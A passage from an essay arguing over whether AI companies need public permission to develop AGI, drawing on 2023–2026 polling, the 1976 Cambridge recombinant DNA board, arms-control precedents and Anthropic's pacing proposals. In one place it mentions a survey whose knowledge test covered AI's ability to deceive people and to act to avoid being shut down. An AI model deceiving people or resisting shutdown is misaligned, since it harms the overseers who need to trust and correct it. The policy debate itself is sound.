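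Advocacy sponsors have affected the results less than one might expect. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% support for a pause on AI research, compared with 58 to 61% in YouGov's polls, and suggested that its more neutral framing might explain the difference. AI Impacts reports that a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which it warns is an advocacy group, found 49% support for a "legally enforced pause". This was the lowest support that any of the three pollsters found, perhaps because "legally enforced" sounds severe.

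A poll's wording can affect its results more than its sponsor does. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, dated 3 May, apparently in 2024, the same 1,053 people answered two similar questions. Half agreed that it would be good to stop AI progress or slow it significantly, but 83% chose slower when they had to pick between faster and slower, with no middle option. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 2026, in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Because that poll included a middle option, its 64% is the better guide to what people think about speed.

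Dislike of AI is easier to find in polls than support for banning it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. But dislike is weaker evidence for Samuel's argument, because people can dislike something without wanting to forbid it, which was Masley's point about the mosque. Views are also mixed. In Annenberg's first wave, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59% thought AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that shouldn't be crossed, while 66% thought it would let humanity push beyond its current limits.

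### How firmly people hold these views

Some opinions about AI change quickly. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Their first and second answers about AI's likely impact on the country correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%.

Democrats have also become warier of AI than Republicans, reversing the pattern of 2024. In the May 2024 survey, 76% of Republicans but only 43% of Democrats thought it would be good to stop AI or slow it significantly. By September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Rutgers found that Democrats had more confidence than Republicans in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest, but less by August 2026. The presidency had changed hands in between, and President Trump opposed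 slowing AI down, so people's answers about AI probably partly reflect their opinion of the president.

Discussion also changes people's minds. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Their views changed significantly, and changed more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an AI agent spoke for them. They weren't deciding whether AGI should exist, but there is little reason to think opinions on that question are more fixed.

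A preference this changeable doesn't give the companies the considered permission they need, though a critic can fairly say that it isn't a considered refusal either. Support for regulation, however, has held steady while the parties swapped positions on other questions.

Another objection is that voters don't care much about AI. The AI Policy Institute conceded in 2023 that AI was less salient than other political issues. By autumn 2026, data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races, but about four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. A voter who wants stricter rules but trusts neither party to write them has no obvious way to vote for those rules, so public opinion on AI could be strong and still have little effect on elections.

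Many people who use AI heavily share these opinions. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users and 50% of all adults were worried about AI. In Annenberg's survey, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used it in the past month.

All of this evidence is American, however. PauseAI lists a YouGov poll in which over 60% of Britons supported a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, but the United States and Britain together contain only about one in twenty of the people Samuel's proverb would include.

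### Faster horses

People who couldn't have designed a car could still recognize the danger of being hit by one, and towns imposed speed limits without requiring voters to understand the engine. Henry Ford's supposed remark that customers would have asked for faster horses is meant to show that the public is too ignorant to judge inventions, but the remark is about coming up with inventions. Nobody has traced the line to Ford's lifetime, and Samuel calls the attribution dubious.

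The public does know little about AI, though. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Using AI had apparently made daily users more confident without teaching them much. They scored 49%, but 82% of them believed they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults.

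People who know more about AI seem to be more worried about it, which suggests that opposition doesn't come from ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do. Among high scorers, 79% considered human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the test included AI's ability to deceive people and to act to avoid being shut down, which gave an advantage to anyone who already believed that AI does alarming things. In the same survey, 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development. An AI executive might cite that as the informed view, but given the Rutgers results, claiming expertise is weak evidence of having it.

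Colson answers that voters should choose the direction of policy and leave the details to policymakers. But his own institute sometimes asks the public about details. The 2024 survey asked whether Congress should restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, after a paragraph of arguments on each side. Of the respondents, 61% said yes and 30% said they didn't know, which was a sensible answer to a question about a policy detail.

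Whether AGI should exist depends on technical facts as well as on the direction people want society to take. A person might welcome AGI if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million and refuse it if the chance were one in twenty, but she can't work out the actual chance by thinking about what kind of society she wants. The popular answer, "not until it's safe", deals with this quite well because the public sets the condition and somebody competent has to judge whether a company has met it.

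Most people don't want AI companies to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Quinnipiac asked in March whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% didn't know enough to say. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. People who want scientists and regulators to decide aren't quite asking for what affects everyone to be decided by everyone, though they may still want elected politicians to choose the regulators.

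### Eight residents of Cambridge

Polls record what people think before they have studied a question, but in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, found out what a few people thought after studying one.

Harvard was planning a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. Researchers had already voluntarily paused certain experiments, and the National Institutes of Health had just issued safety guidelines for the work it funded. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended it.

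The city manager then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up of eight residents. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a structural engineer, a physician, a philosopher of science and a nun who worked in a hospital. None of them did recombinant DNA research. Over about four months they heard scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which supporters and opponents questioned each other.

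In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, under stricter conditions than the federal guidelines set. It wanted a community representative on each institution's safety committee, tests of the bacteria for antibiotic resistance, health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the work. The council turned the recommendations into law the following month. The board also argued in its report, as Samuel later would, that the value of knowledge can't justify putting the public at risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept that risk.

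This is good evidence that laypeople can judge technical research. The board settled policy details as well as a direction, which is more than Colson would ask, and biologists could work with the result. It also didn't refuse out of fear, which should encourage a company that expects any public body to say no.

But the board differed from the public. An official chose its members, several had professional training, and they studied the question for months, which a whole electorate will never do. Their question was also easier than whether to build AGI. They could visit a laboratory and ask what would happen if a flask broke, and biologists could test whether weakened bacteria survived outside. Nobody can yet run a comparable test on an AI system more capable than its makers.

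Local approval also did not cover everyone at risk. An epidemic would have spread to neighboring Somerville, whose residents had no seat on the board. If Cambridge had refused, Harvard could have moved the experiments to a town that allowed them.

Finally, the board had time to learn because Harvard waited for it to finish. A public body studying AGI would need the companies to wait as well.

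## Whether AGI can be held back, and the companies' case for building it

Harvard waited because Cambridge's city council had the power to make it wait. The third objection Samuel addresses is that nobody has such power over AI, because technological progress can't be stopped. She replies with cases where people have limited a technology.

Those cases easily refute the claim that nobody can ever limit a technology. But history gives much less support to Samuel's other conclusion from the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, that people have rightly sought "democratic input" on technologies that could wipe out humanity. If they have, AI companies are breaking with an established custom.

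### Six precedents

| Limit | Who decided | The public's part | Timing | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on human cloning, from the late 1990s | Mostly legislatures | Elected representatives voted | Before anyone had cloned a person | No confirmed case of a cloned person |
| Bans on editing the genes of future children | Legislatures and regulators | Mostly through representatives | Many came before the technique was practical | One scientist broke the taboo in 2018 |
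| Asilomar conference, 1975 | Scientists | None | Soon after the first experiments | Scientists kept to their pause, then replaced it with safety rules |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Governments | Some legislatures ratified it | Before anyone put nuclear weapons in orbit | No known case of a nuclear weapon stationed in space |
| Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, 1968 | Governments | Some legislatures ratified it | 23 years after the first bomb | Nine countries now have nuclear weapons |
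| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Governments | Some legislatures ratified it | After several countries had built stockpiles | The Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale |

Human cloning is Samuel's best example of a technology that was held back. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and within a few years elected legislatures in many countries had outlawed the cloning of people. Polls showed that voters overwhelmingly disliked the idea. Even so, the US Congress debated a ban several times and never enacted one.

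The Chinese scientist He Jiankui defied the rules on gene editing. In 2018 he announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, making changes they could pass on to their children. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The Asilomar conference is a poor example of public consent. In 1974, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide what to do next. The researchers behind the conference organised a moratorium, as Samuel writes, but the conference mostly ended it by agreeing on safety rules under which work could resume. Residents of Cambridge were given a say a year later, only because their council insisted on it.

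Governments negotiated all three treaties long after the most important decision about nuclear weapons, which was to build them. The United States built the bomb in secret, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. The Nonproliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons and barred its other members from acquiring any. It has probably done a lot of good, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and far fewer did. But an AI treaty on the same model would let today's leading companies keep AGI and stop everyone else from building it, which isn't what Samuel wants.

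So restraint is possible, but asking the public first is not customary. Samuel's fifth premise requires only that restraint be possible. But she would have to stop suggesting that AI companies are breaking with past practice, and admit that public permission for AGI would be new.

### Profit and inspection

The two limits that held best, on cloning people and on putting nuclear weapons in space, concerned things that hardly anybody wanted. Cloned babies had no obvious market, and a missile in a silo was cheaper and easier to control than one in orbit. AGI is different. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

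AGI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes large specialised plants, and inspectors know what to look for. Biology is much harder to police, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI falls in between. Training a leading model takes data centres full of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but the same chips also run chatbots and weather forecasts. An inspector in the building couldn't tell whether the chips were training a model without access to the company's software and records.

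AGI development is easier to control because few are building it. In *On Inevitability*, the blogger Borretti points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, whereas only the United States and China are in the AI race. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons would have been much easier to call inevitable than AGI. That's a good reply to the objection, although two countries are enough for a race.

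A ban on AGI would also have to be obeyed more strictly than the earlier limits were. When He Jiankui broke one of those limits, his experiment affected a few children. If one laboratory secretly built a superintelligence that nobody could control, the ban would have failed even if everyone else had obeyed it.

### The companies' case

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Altman still described it that way in 2025, as O'Sullivan notes. OpenAI also promised in the charter that if a careful project with similar values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The stated mission therefore required only that someone build AGI well, not that OpenAI do so.

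Anthropic has a more developed case, which its chief executive sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. On this view, a careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry by publishing its safety methods and giving rivals a reason to copy them.

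Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when the careful company is in the lead, so in his view Anthropic has to build powerful models. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

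Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he does reason that way about countries, and the rival he has in mind is China. He writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that not building it would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

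The counterfactual argument is that other companies, and at least one authoritarian government, will keep trying to build AGI whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic drops out, the world gets the same technology with fewer safeguards, and the public has no more say than before. A company that cares about the public should therefore keep working on AGI.

Samuel doesn't answer this argument in her essay. Her reply about inevitability shows that a society can stop a technology, but it doesn't show what one company should do when society hasn't stopped it.

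### Does being safer give a company the right?

If Anthropic's existence lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, to use invented figures, everyone would have a reason to be glad it exists, but they wouldn't have given it permission to build AGI. A patient whose only other option is a drunk surgeon has every reason to choose the sober one, but the sober surgeon still has to ask before operating. Likewise, OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity is a good aim, but it doesn't entitle the company to decide what risks humanity should take.

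People are sometimes justified in acting without permission. During a fire in 1849, the mayor of San Francisco had a man's house blown up to stop the flames from spreading, and California's supreme court later ruled that he owed the owner nothing. An AI company might claim to be in a similar position, but the mayor held public office, had no time to consult anyone and hadn't started the fire. The AI companies have had years to ask, and they are most of the competitors in the race they hope to make safer.

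Émile Torres calls what the AI companies are doing a form of tyranny. In Truthdig, Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing a new compound that might spontaneously explode and kill everyone in North America, and says the authorities would scramble to stop it. Amodei could reply that, unlike the fertiliser's risk, the risk from AI can be reduced by its developers. But a company that chooses how much risk to run is choosing for everyone it exposes, so if Amodei is right, the public has more to decide, including how much risk to accept.

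"Tyranny" is still too strong a word for companies that legislatures can regulate or shut down. It fits better if, as philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold, someone with unchecked power over you dominates you even when he treats you kindly. Anthropic's voluntary safeguards are a mild example of this. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei describes them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can withdraw them whenever it likes.

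Torres also thinks the public would probably vote to end the whole project if it could. The polls don't support that, since more Americans want to slow AI down than to stop it.

### If nobody else waits

The counterfactual argument is much stronger against asking one company to stop than against a law that applies to all of them. If Anthropic alone stopped, its rivals would gain its customers and probably many of its researchers. A law requiring every American company to get permission would not give any of them this advantage over the others.

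The remaining difficulty is China. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of it. If so, they would keep their lead through a three-month pause but would probably lose it during a two-year pause unless China paused too. Samuel's position therefore has a real drawback if the public refuses permission for long. But voters might prefer the danger of falling behind China to the danger of AGI. Amodei gives reasons to think they would be wrong, but he does not give reasons to let companies make the choice.

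O'Sullivan argues that the inevitability of AGI is a political claim. He thinks technology executives who say nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them. He also argues that the claim is partly self-fulfilling. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments hold off regulating to avoid handicapping their own companies. Each company then justifies its speed by pointing to competitors who might be less careful.

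O'Sullivan is right that people made these choices, but that doesn't mean any one of them could reverse the result. A price war is also made up of choices, and no single shop can end it by charging more. Changing the outcome takes an agreement or a law, and O'Sullivan's suggestions include both: international limits on the most dangerous research, and a requirement that developers demonstrate safety before deployment.

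A race can also continue after the reason for it is gone. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would get there first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost all his colleagues stayed. A company that relies on the counterfactual argument should be able to say what news about its rivals would make it stop. Amodei does name one condition for stopping, which is Anthropic coming to believe that it can't build AI safely. But that condition isn't about rivals, and Anthropic would decide whether it had been met.

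### The cost of asking first

Asking for permission takes time, and some people may die during the delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that if people die because AI that could have saved them was held back, their deaths are "a form of murder".

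Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the general argument in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He thinks people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He argues that society learns by trial and error and can usually correct problems as they appear, and that basing policy on fear of the worst case would prevent the best outcomes.

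Thierer allows for precaution when the harm would be probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Extinction is irreversible and catastrophic, so the dispute is over how probable it is and how soon it might happen. His usual remedy, correcting mistakes afterwards, would be impossible. The companies would also find it awkward to use his argument, because their own warnings supply much of the case for an exception.

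Some opponents of restrictions in 2026 put more weight on competition. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and that whoever wins AI wins (Merchant 2026, *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*). Parekh writes that when several AI executives endorsed a slowdown that month, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

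Delaying AGI could do real harm, but that harm can be compared with the harm of going ahead. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should therefore refuse to wait, because there is almost no risk to reduce, while someone who puts it at 5% should wait if the time would lower that risk even a little.

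Whether a pause would help depends on what researchers could do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

### From an elected board to a 14-day wait

In the 2016 interview in which Altman imagined resenting the people who "get to decide what happens to me", he said OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. The plan would have given the public a formal say, though not necessarily a veto. OpenAI never carried it out. In Truthdig, Torres calls the promise an outright lie, but Altman may have meant it in 2016 and dropped it later.

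Clark came close to Samuel's position in a speech at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) said in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the rest of the world "will surely want—and deserves—a vote over this". But instead of a vote, he proposed that AI companies listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and others, and that the public force companies to share data on whatever worried it, such as jobs or children's safety. That would be government oversight, with the public setting some of the agenda.

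The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in the same month, October 2025, does ask for public permission. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed it. The second condition is essentially Samuel's demand, applied to superintelligence rather than AGI. The statement doesn't say how buy-in would be measured, or whether people outside the country where a company is based would count.

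The companies' staff and leaders moved towards supporting oversight in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to control the speed, but they didn't ask for a public vote on whether to build AGI. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, a narrower question than whether companies should build it.

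The White House accord of 29 September was mostly self-regulation. Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and supervision by their own boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is "morally binding" by its own terms, but it gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Doing so would turn it into government oversight.

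Amodei's November proposals go considerably further. He wants a law that would let the government or licensed outside testers block a model's training inside the company as well as its release. A company would also have to wait, for 60 to 90 days according to Parekh, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" in such a close race (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

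The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants the race to stop. He had compared it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Karpf objects to who is in charge. Amodei compares the outside evaluators that Anthropic now allows into its offices to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the supervisors are there because the government requires them. He expects evaluators either to be paid by the industry or to earn so much less than the people they watch that they end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Karpf was writing about the September essay, and the November proposals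 partly address his objection because they would make evaluators a legal requirement, though the industry's higher salaries would still attract evaluators.

Voters' influence also depends on which government makes the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's June 2026 blueprint that would copy state laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which would let voters seek stricter rules from their state governments as well as the federal government.

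If Congress passed Amodei's law, elected representatives would have approved a way of deciding which models companies may train. That would give the public much more say than it had in 2024. But the law would allow refusals only on grounds of safety and security, so a company could go ahead with a model that passed every test even if 90% of voters didn't want it to exist.
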